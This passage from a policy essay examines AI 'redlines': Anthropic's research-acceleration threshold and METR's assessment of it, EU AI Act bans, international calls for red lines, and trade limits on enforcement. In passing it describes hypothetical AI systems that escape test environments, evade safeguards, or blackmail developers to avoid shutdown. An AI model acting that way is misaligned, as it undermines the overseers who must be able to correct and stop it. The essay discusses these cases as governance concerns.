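This share matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9. The simplest division assigns 80 percent of that, or 0.72, to AI, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace, the total speed-up would have to be 2.25, which is above METR's central estimate but inside its confidence interval.

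The difference in comparison periods has the opposite effect. Version 3.0 compared progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024, while METR used a later period. If progress was already 20 percent faster in METR's period, a speed-up of 1.9 would become almost 2.3 when measured against the policy's period. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Another careful reader could conclude that it was just short. When the estimates are this close, whoever interprets the threshold's wording has great influence over whether it counts as crossed.

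### What the public could see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR could still report that it had found no clear bottlenecks.

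Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because publishing how to speed up AI research could spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. It justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a government inspector bound by confidentiality. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

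The August risk report is harder to defend. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

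The public statement may have been literally true, but a reader who learned that the figure was below 2 could still have imagined 1.3, and would not have known that Anthropic considered a crossing plausible. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed what METR called the "early warning threshold".

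In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR later found.

### A crossing based on expected progress

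Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording of two amendments to the prospectus. In the first, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the second, filed on 10 November, it announced that it had met it. Anthropic based this announcement on "what we expect from future models" and on its general pace of improvement, not on observations of current models.

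Anthropic's system card for its new Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model's tests and risks, was dated the day before. The company judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

If doubling the pace of progress is dangerous, a company should prepare before it happens, and a threshold that counts forecasts allows for that. Anthropic's 2025 definition had already included projected acceleration, so the company didn't invent this distinction in November. Given METR's uncertainty about the cause of the speed-up, it was also defensible for Anthropic to claim only that it expected to cross the threshold.

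An early warning is useful mainly if it changes what somebody does. Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5.2, delay its next model or reduce its use of AI in research. Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July, was still current on 2 December, three weeks after the announcement, so Anthropic had not added a stricter consequence by then. The clearest change was that investors and the public now knew Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

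That disclosure has some value of its own because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can easily punish it for a weak risk report. Securities law may therefore have put more pressure on Anthropic to be candid about the threshold than its safety policy did, although investors mainly need to know whether their money is at risk.

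### Did the policy work?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company defined a measurable threshold, let outsiders investigate for eleven weeks, and announced that it had crossed the threshold, which could attract regulation. Few of the limits proposed for other conditions of production have got that far. The New Delhi brief sets no numerical threshold for market concentration or water use, and Meta has not given independent researchers comparable access to study its moderation contractors.

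The critics care more about what followed. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably agree more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead.

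Anthropic's business plans strengthen the accusation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's October prospectus, describes the core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. This makes the threshold very different from a limit on groundwater. A data-centre operator would usually be glad to use less water if it cost nothing, but Anthropic wants its AI to accelerate research as much as possible, so the indicator that is supposed to warn of danger also measures the success of the business.

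Anthropic replies that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. Amodei's September essay called on AI companies to slow the pace of improvement, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. If Anthropic paused and its competitors didn't, companies that let in fewer outside evaluators might release equally dangerous models a few months later.

This is a serious argument against an unconditional pause, but not against every binding consequence. Anthropic could promise to pause if its two closest competitors accepted the same terms, and it would give up little unless they agreed. It could also commit in advance to steps it can take alone, such as giving a government body the unredacted evidence or limiting how much research its models do without human approval. Nothing in the current policy would force Anthropic to take any of these steps after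 the threshold is crossed.

Anthropic has used its freedom to revise the policy before, on a smaller scale. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. In its next policy, it clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months to avoid rushed tests. The lapse was minor, the company reported it voluntarily, and its reason for the extension was sensible. An outside regulator might have agreed to the same change. But Anthropic didn't need to persuade anyone, and the same freedom allowed it to remove the commitment to pause.

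Anthropic's threshold no longer counts as a redline because crossing it has no set consequence. It is closer to a public warning, and the evidence from August suggests that even a warning needs an outsider to check it. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it doesn't stop them from writing less demanding ones.

### Outside assessors inside companies

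Anthropic has tried to address the problem of checking itself by bringing in outsiders. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. As written, these terms clearly improve on those of the November assessment, where Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

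Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected that comparison a month before the company announced the terms. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

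METR's findings are the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. While Anthropic was trying to sell shares, METR told the public that the company had understated the acceleration. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't expel an examiner after a bad report, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to do its next assessment. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but access is valuable to an organisation that studies advanced AI. Even with perfect access and complete independence, METR could only report that the threshold had been crossed, because it has no power to impose a consequence.

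Anthropic's internal governance is a partial substitute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust can request outside reviews of risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. The trustees could in principle press for a pause through the directors they elect. But the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

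### OpenAI's higher threshold

OpenAI also set a threshold for AI that improves AI. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the most serious level would apply if the company had an AI agent better than human research scientists, or if AI cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it took in 2024 and kept it there for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

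That consequence is firmer than Anthropic's, but the threshold is much further away. A company whose pace of progress had doubled, as METR estimates Anthropic's has, would be well short of a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so its promise to stop depended partly on what its rivals did.

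Chan and Huamani report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If METR gets comparable data from both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could at least measure them in the same way, which neither company can do for the other.

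## Bans on uses and capabilities

Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause because no law required it. But companies must comply with Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits a list of AI practices throughout the European Union. Article 5 is the most developed example of the better-known kind of redline, which limits what people do with AI or what an AI system can do. Since September 2025, campaigners have also been trying to persuade governments to agree on such redlines internationally.

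### Article 5 of the AI Act

The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025. All of them have conditions or exceptions.

| Forbidden practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Only if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
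| Social scoring | Only if it leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras for facial recognition databases | Only if the scraping is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Except for medical or safety reasons |
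| Using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions or religion | Except for some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |

In July 2026 lawmakers added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude images without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

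A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €1.4 billion, compared with €600 million for breaching the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

The conditions narrow the bans considerably. A shopping app that used hidden cues to make customers choose a slightly more expensive pair of shoes would probably be legal because the harm is small. But a conditional ban may be easier to police than an absolute one. Schwab and colleagues found in their study of twenty jurisdictions that 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions specify no way to detect a breach, a much higher share than among conditional ones. Absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans mostly belong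 to administrative systems that already have supervisors.

The ban on scraping faces comes closest to limiting production. A company can breach it by using AI to collect the images, before any police force searches the database. But it covers only databases for facial recognition, so a developer can gather billions of ordinary pictures to train an image generator without breaching Article 5.

The best-known fine for this kind of scraping was imposed under a different law in September 2024, five months before the ban took effect, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building its database. National authorities have been able to impose fines under Article 5 only since August 2025. Slow early enforcement wouldn't prove that the bans are failing, because a company that abandons an illegal product may leave no public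 record. Less reassuringly, according to Schwab and colleagues, none of the dedicated AI regulators in their sample, including the EU's AI Office, has an explicit duty to watch for breaches of a prohibition.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual session. Its lead organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations supported it at launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*.

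The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories. Fifteen of the people have won a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer also signed, but neither company did. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

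The signatories asked governments to agree on redlines by the end of 2026 and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign doesn't endorse specific redlines and wants scientists and diplomats to define them. One of its examples is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, a principle the United States and China have already accepted. Another is a ban on AI that deceives users into thinking they are talking to a human.

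The organisers report that their workshops converged on six areas:

- mass manipulation
- children's safety
- loss of human control over AI
- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons

The list does not treat human rights and justice as a separate area, although participants at another expert meeting, the Seventh Athens Roundtable, included it. This omission greatly affects how the list fits existing law. Schwab and colleagues calculate that eight of the Article 5 prohibitions, including those on scraping faces and live biometric identification, fall outside the six areas. They call these bans the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample. The campaign's examples do include mass surveillance, so its organisers evidently don't oppose such bans.

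The OECD-hosted post says developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a redline. It compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must show that the chance of an accident is extremely low before switching on the plant. But the post concedes that developers of current large language models "probably" can't prove this, because nobody understands the models well enough and users keep finding new ways around their safeguards.

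Read strictly, this requirement would keep every leading chatbot off the market. Most leading models would also fail the New Delhi brief's disclosure redlines as soon as they took effect. The post responds that the necessary level of safety depends on what humanity needs, not on what developers can currently achieve, and that developers may have to invent new kinds of AI. This position is consistent, but it makes a quick international agreement much less likely.

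### The response from governments

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international redlines on what AI must never do. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he addressed the countries in AI's supply chains as well as those that host its developers. He also complained that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI".

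Concentrated power is a central concern of the New Delhi brief, but Türk's clearest example of an unacceptable system was one that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid a shutdown. Countries that refine gallium or make chip-making machines could help enforce such redlines by refusing to supply a developer that violated them. Kenya and Chile have less such leverage, and their interest is instead in limiting the harm that AI production does within their borders.

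Two weeks later, governments made their own statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

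This would attach only a mild consequence to crossing a redline. The statement sets no thresholds, so the institution would first have to negotiate them. Crossing one would then trigger a meeting, and the developer would lose nothing unless the governments there agreed to act. The meeting could still be valuable if it gave governments time to prepare for a dangerous capability before other developers acquired it.

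Kenya, Ireland and Singapore all signed, and each has dealt domestically with the conditions under which AI is produced. The statement warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but it doesn't mention labour, energy, water or market concentration. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The most capable models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, so the signatories had little direct authority over development, though they could regulate sales in their own markets.

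CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect welcomed the governments' statement on 24 September but asked for more. Their main request, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, until developers can do it safely. They object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want governments to turn these into one common threshold that outsiders verify. They also want an independent authority with the power to enforce safety rules, including on models that a company uses only internally. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed their statement, including the Future of Life Institute. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), separately called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

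This request, like Anthropic's research threshold, concerns how a company makes AI, but it comes from campaigners best known for opposing dangerous uses and capabilities. They can therefore support a limit on production when it would prevent catastrophic harm. They have not made a similar request about moderators' working hours or data centres' water use.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt on 9 November 2026, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and AI companies signed. The two published lists of signatories differ slightly. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's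 Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

Google, Meta and the governments of China and the United States did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, so the US government was at least willing to listen.

The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers agreed to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, but the declaration doesn't specify when they must shut a model down. They also agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse.

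Governments promised confidential channels for employees and others to report "systemic risks" without retaliation. These would help an engineer who discovered that a model had evaded its safeguards, but would probably not help a content moderator with a non-disclosure agreement and no access to counselling, because one contractor's treatment of its staff is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

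Stanciuc reports that CeSIA criticized the Paris Call as too weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair if one expected redlines, but the declaration is more useful as a first step than the criticism suggests, because governments can't enforce a common limit until they have comparable tests. However, the signatories set no date for agreeing on limits, so nothing obliges them to do so.

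| Document | Date | What would follow a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call | 22 September 2025 | Enforcement by governments, in a form they would have to negotiate |
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | A possible meeting of states |
| Civil society statement | 24 September 2026 | Action by an independent authority with legal powers |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Nothing specific, though developers must be able to shut models down |

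By early December, governments had not reached the agreement on redlines that the Global Call wanted by the end of the year. They had produced statements of intent, a plan for common evaluations and the idea of a new institution. None of these set a threshold or required a developer to stop. Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Guterres was still asking the Security Council for common baselines.

### The specification problem

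AI researchers disagree about whether redlines would work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews were about automating AI research, which 20 of the 25 considered one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field defined a redline broadly for participants, as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

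Participants were split on redlines. Even supporters thought they would be difficult to put into practice, and five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. One former employee of a leading company called redlines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This describes the trade-off fairly well, since a fixed rule stops people from using judgement but also from giving in to pressure.

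The study is better evidence about researchers' reasons than about how many hold each view. Only 14 percent of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude, to sort the transcripts by opinion for their charts. The interviews took place more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which may have changed some researchers' views.

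Field and colleagues call one objection the specification problem. The more precisely someone defines a redline, the less closely it matches the risk that motivated it. For example, governments might want to forbid AI that improves itself beyond human control, but one participant pointed out that even compiler optimisation, a routine way of making programs run faster, might count as self-improvement.

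A ban on any model that scores above 80 percent on a fixed set of research tasks would be much easier to apply. But a company could run ten thousand copies of a model that scores 75 percent, and together they might accelerate research more than one better model. The ban would allow this, but it could stop a less dangerous project whose model scored 85 percent only because its training data included similar tasks.

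Limits on production have this problem to varying degrees. If residents want to protect an aquifer, a minimum groundwater level measures almost exactly what they care about. A two-hour daily limit on viewing disturbing videos is a looser proxy, but clinical examinations can show when legislators need to tighten it.

A redline against runaway AI is much harder to correct from experience, because it is meant to prevent even one occurrence. Near misses, such as a model escaping a test environment, provide some evidence. But a long period without a disaster could mean that the threshold is well chosen, that it is far too strict, or that no developer has yet built a model capable of causing one.

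Timing is difficult for the same reason. One participant worried that an early redline would block beneficial research and a late one would be useless when people needed it. Another expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" later. Redlines on labour or water involve less of this uncertainty because the harm is already visible, although many companies would breach them from the start.

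### Why national bans mostly target uses

Negotiators who tried to base an agreement on national law would find little on the most dangerous capabilities. Most of the bans that Schwab and colleagues collected are on uses, and only 24 are on capabilities. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability bans.

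Only one prohibition in the sample concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking capabilities. The true number of such prohibitions may be a little higher, since the sample excludes national security and defence rules. It also excludes the United States and China, where a ban on developing a capability would matter most.

Countries that do address loss of control approach it differently. Ethics guidelines in the Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. An assessment framework in New South Wales limits self-replication and requires kill switches. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies when developers should not proceed. The four share no threshold or trigger, so adopting one internationally would mean setting aside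 the other three.

Schwab and colleagues found that bans are most common where legislators could add them to an older body of law, such as criminal law or online safety rules. A legislature can fairly easily extend an existing offence to cover AI-generated abuse images, but it has no equivalent tradition of forbidding a general-purpose tool because of what it might be able to do.

Enforcement is uneven too. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, might find that a model can help someone make a weapon, but it has no power to make the developer change the model. Enforcing a redline on capabilities would require that power, because the redline's main advantage over a ban on uses is that someone can stop the system before anyone misuses it.

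By the same reasoning, limits on production should be easier to introduce than limits on capabilities. Labour inspectorates, competition authorities and water regulators are much older than AI, and many can already fine or close a business. Ireland's electricity regulator restricted data-centre connections without needing a theory of AI risk. The study didn't test this, and existing institutions have often failed to protect the people the New Delhi brief focuses on. But a government can start protecting data workers by strengthening an inspectorate, whereas to ban a dangerous capability it may have to create both a test for that capability and an authority to enforce the ban.

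### A short list or a longer one

The organisers of the Global Call want redlines to be the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. Countries that compete over chips and markets share an interest in preventing an engineered pandemic, because it would cross their borders, but not in cheaper computing power for universities in Nairobi or higher wages for annotators. Adding those subjects would give the states that profit from current arrangements a reason to reject the whole agreement, much as governments resisted South Africa's attempt to raise labour and minerals at the G20.

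A short list also makes sense because the remedy is severe. If a contractor injures a moderator, a court can order compensation and the contractor can change its practices. But compensation would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay or collect it. According to the OECD-hosted post, fines and liability can't deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, so developers must prove safety beforehand. Requiring such proof for every serious harm would make it very hard to release any product, and governments might respond by enforcing none of the redlines strictly.

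The argument works better for an international treaty than for AI governance as a whole. Every developer could respect the campaign's limits in all six areas while Sama's moderators still watched footage of murders without adequate care and a data centre drained its neighbours' wells. These harms have already happened or are much closer than a loss of human control. Some are also irreversible for the people involved, since a worker may never fully recover from severe trauma.

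A redline on a finished system can add to the harm done in producing it. To stop a model from generating child abuse material, a developer needs filters that recognise it, and people often have to label disturbing examples to train those filters. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Sama's workers in Kenya to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for this purpose. A government that requires such filters should keep that protection for children, but also limit the labellers' exposure and make the developer pay for their care.

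The limits that all states can accept are also not a neutral measure of importance, because states agree most easily on limits that require them to give up little. The United States and China could both accept human control of nuclear launches without giving up a profitable industry, whereas a limit on market concentration would affect their largest companies. Production is therefore absent from the six areas partly because of who can block an agreement.

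It is possible to support both kinds of redline. The Global Call's signatories include Kate Crawford, whose book *Atlas of AI* describes the minerals, energy and labour behind the technology. A reasonable division would put a few catastrophic risks in an international agreement and leave most limits on production to national law, where governments can adjust them to local wages and water supplies. But diplomats and campaigners have limited time. When civil society coalitions took their demands to the UN in July 2026, they kept the baselines on production but dropped the redlines, and national governments may not adopt them if they fear losing investment.

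## Enforcing limits across borders

A government that limits how companies produce AI can enforce those limits only within its own territory and market. AI companies spread their production across many countries, so even a well-drafted limit may change very little.

### Moving production and hiding evidence

A company can avoid a national limit most simply by leaving the country. Meta moved content moderation from Kenya to Ghana, and some data centre projects may have gone to Johor because of Singapore's pause on construction. Leaving is easier when a company has less to abandon. A moderation contract ties up little more than desks and laptops, while a finished data centre can be worth billions of dollars. A government therefore has the most leverage over a data centre once it is running, but that is also when officials are least willing to close it.

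A company that stays may still keep the evidence secret. In 2021 The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, sued a newspaper to avoid disclosing how much water Google's data centres used there. The city had the meter readings, so the only obstacle to disclosure was its legal claim that the figure was Google's trade secret. More than a year later the city gave up and released the numbers. Google had used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021, over a quarter of the city's total.

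Foreign regulators usually don't have measurements from the factories, and collecting evidence abroad can be dangerous. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and detained five employees. The firm had reportedly looked into forced labour in supply chains from Xinjiang. A regulator can ask another government for help, but that government has little reason to prove that factories in its country broke the rules.

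Legislators can respond by making the producer prove that a condition holds, as a disclosure redline does. Some countries have signed trade agreements that may restrict this option.

### What recent US trade agreements forbid

CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compares ten "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade" that the United States has concluded since 2025. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. All ten partners promised not to discriminate against American digital products, and some went further. The details for Malaysia come from the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

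| Partner | Commitment | Limit on production it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies "in law or in fact" | Taxes that give countries a share of AI profits |
| Malaysia | No requirement to hand over technology, a production process, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business | Disclosure redlines |
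| Cambodia | No digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce" | Gatekeeper rules like the EU's |
| Bangladesh | The US may bring back higher tariffs if talks about a breach fail | Any limit the US considers a breach |

Suppose Malaysia imposed a 3 percent tax on all digital revenue above 1 billion ringgit, and eight of the nine companies above that level were American. The tax would treat every company alike, but the United States could still use the words "in fact" to argue that it was discriminatory. The United States could make the same complaint about gatekeeper thresholds, because most of the largest technology companies are American. The New Delhi brief calls for tax and trade reforms that share AI's value with the countries that supply its labour, and these clauses would make such reforms riskier.

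It's less clear whether Malaysia could still adopt a disclosure redline. A developer could hardly claim that its moderators' hours and counselling are proprietary knowledge. It would have a better case for its list of contractors or its labelling instructions, which arguably reveal a production process. The agreement lets a regulator demand source code or an algorithm for a specific investigation, so inspecting one developer under suspicion seems less likely to breach it than requiring every developer to disclose its records before launch. The clause also exempts government procurement, so Malaysia could ask for more when the state is the customer.

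Malaysia can still limit the water that all data centres use, whoever owns them. The agreement recognises Malaysia's "right to regulate in the public interest", but its enforcement article provides no independent tribunal to decide whether a rule is discriminatory. A government that believes the other has broken the agreement can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Either government may do this, but the United States can do far more damage with a tariff than Malaysia can.

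Newswav's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told Parliament the agreement was non-binding. CCIA describes all ten agreements as binding, although each takes effect only after both governments complete their domestic procedures. The text supports CCIA's reading, since nearly every page lists things Malaysia "shall" do. Digital Policy Alert reports that Malaysia also agrees, in an annex, to stop requiring a contribution from American social media and cloud providers. Either country can leave with 180 days' notice, but Malaysia would then risk higher tariffs.

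The same agreement would strengthen some baselines. Malaysia must enforce its labour laws and may not weaken them to attract investment, even in special economic zones. If it exempted data workers in such a zone from limits on working hours, the United States could object. The workers can't bring the complaint themselves, and American officials may care more about exports than about data workers' conditions.

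### Retaliation against digital rules

A country can face retaliation without having signed any agreement. Canada planned a 3 percent tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada dropped it. Canada was vulnerable because it sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States.

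The pressure on the EU has lasted much longer. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. In a joint trade statement that August, the EU promised not to charge large websites for the traffic they send over European networks. It also promised to try to keep its due diligence directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade, including by proposing changes to the common rule on liability. Four days later Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against any country with discriminatory digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, naming the AI developer Mistral as a possible target. The State Department then denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the EU's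 digital rules.

It's hard to tell how much of this worked. The EU removed the common liability rule from the directive in December 2025, but the European Commission had already proposed removing it in February, before the trade statement, and many European companies wanted it removed too. The EU also kept the Digital Markets Act and extended it to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in December 2026. A market of 450 million people evidently gives the EU more room to resist than Canada had, and Kenya would have much less than Canada.

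In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs doesn't authorise tariffs. To punish a digital rule with tariffs, the US government now needs another legal basis, such as an investigation into unfair trade practices. That takes longer, but a finance minister whose country depends on American buyers may still prefer not to risk tariffs.

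### Tools that reach beyond a border

A government can make access to its market depend on how a company produced its AI, wherever the work took place. This works best when the company can't afford to leave. Canada used similar leverage in a law that made large platforms pay for news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 rather than pay.

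Suppose it costs a developer $40 million a year to document labour conditions across its value chain. If Kenya alone required this and the developer earned $15 million there, the developer would probably leave. Five similar countries acting together would put $75 million in revenue at stake, giving the developer a reason to stay. A small country could also accept the proof the developer already prepares for the EU, which would cost almost nothing to resubmit. But the country would then be relying on the EU's thresholds, which might barely cover the problems it cares about.

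Import bans, such as those on goods made with forced labour, let a small country benefit from a larger one's investigations. Malaysia must adopt such a ban within two years of its agreement with the United States taking effect, and under the agreement it "may acknowledge" American findings about particular companies. Using those findings saves Malaysian officials the expense of investigating foreign factories, but leaves the United States to decide which factories deserve attention. The ban covers only goods, so it would not stop an AI model delivered over the internet.

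A government that buys AI can write labour and disclosure conditions into the contract without regulating anyone else. A health ministry that wants a chatbot for its clinics could require the supplier to name its data-work contractors and allow inspections. The supplier can decline to bid, so the ministry needs at least one acceptable alternative. Several ministries or countries could buy together to make the contract more attractive.

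Lenders can set similar conditions. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, requires the companies it finances to meet standards on working conditions and pollution, and in some cases to get the consent of Indigenous peoples. If a borrower breaks these standards, the lender can withhold the next payment. This could influence a locally owned data centre in Africa that needs the loan, but would have little effect on Microsoft and Google, which can pay for their own buildings.

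Export controls work only for countries that supply something others can't easily replace. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips, and its agreement with Malaysia obliges Malaysia to align with those controls. China, which refines almost all the world's gallium, banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban about eleven months later. Kenya's main contribution to AI is labour that companies can buy elsewhere, so withholding it would mostly hurt Kenyan workers. A mineral producer has a stronger position, but buyers will look for other suppliers if it cuts them off too often.

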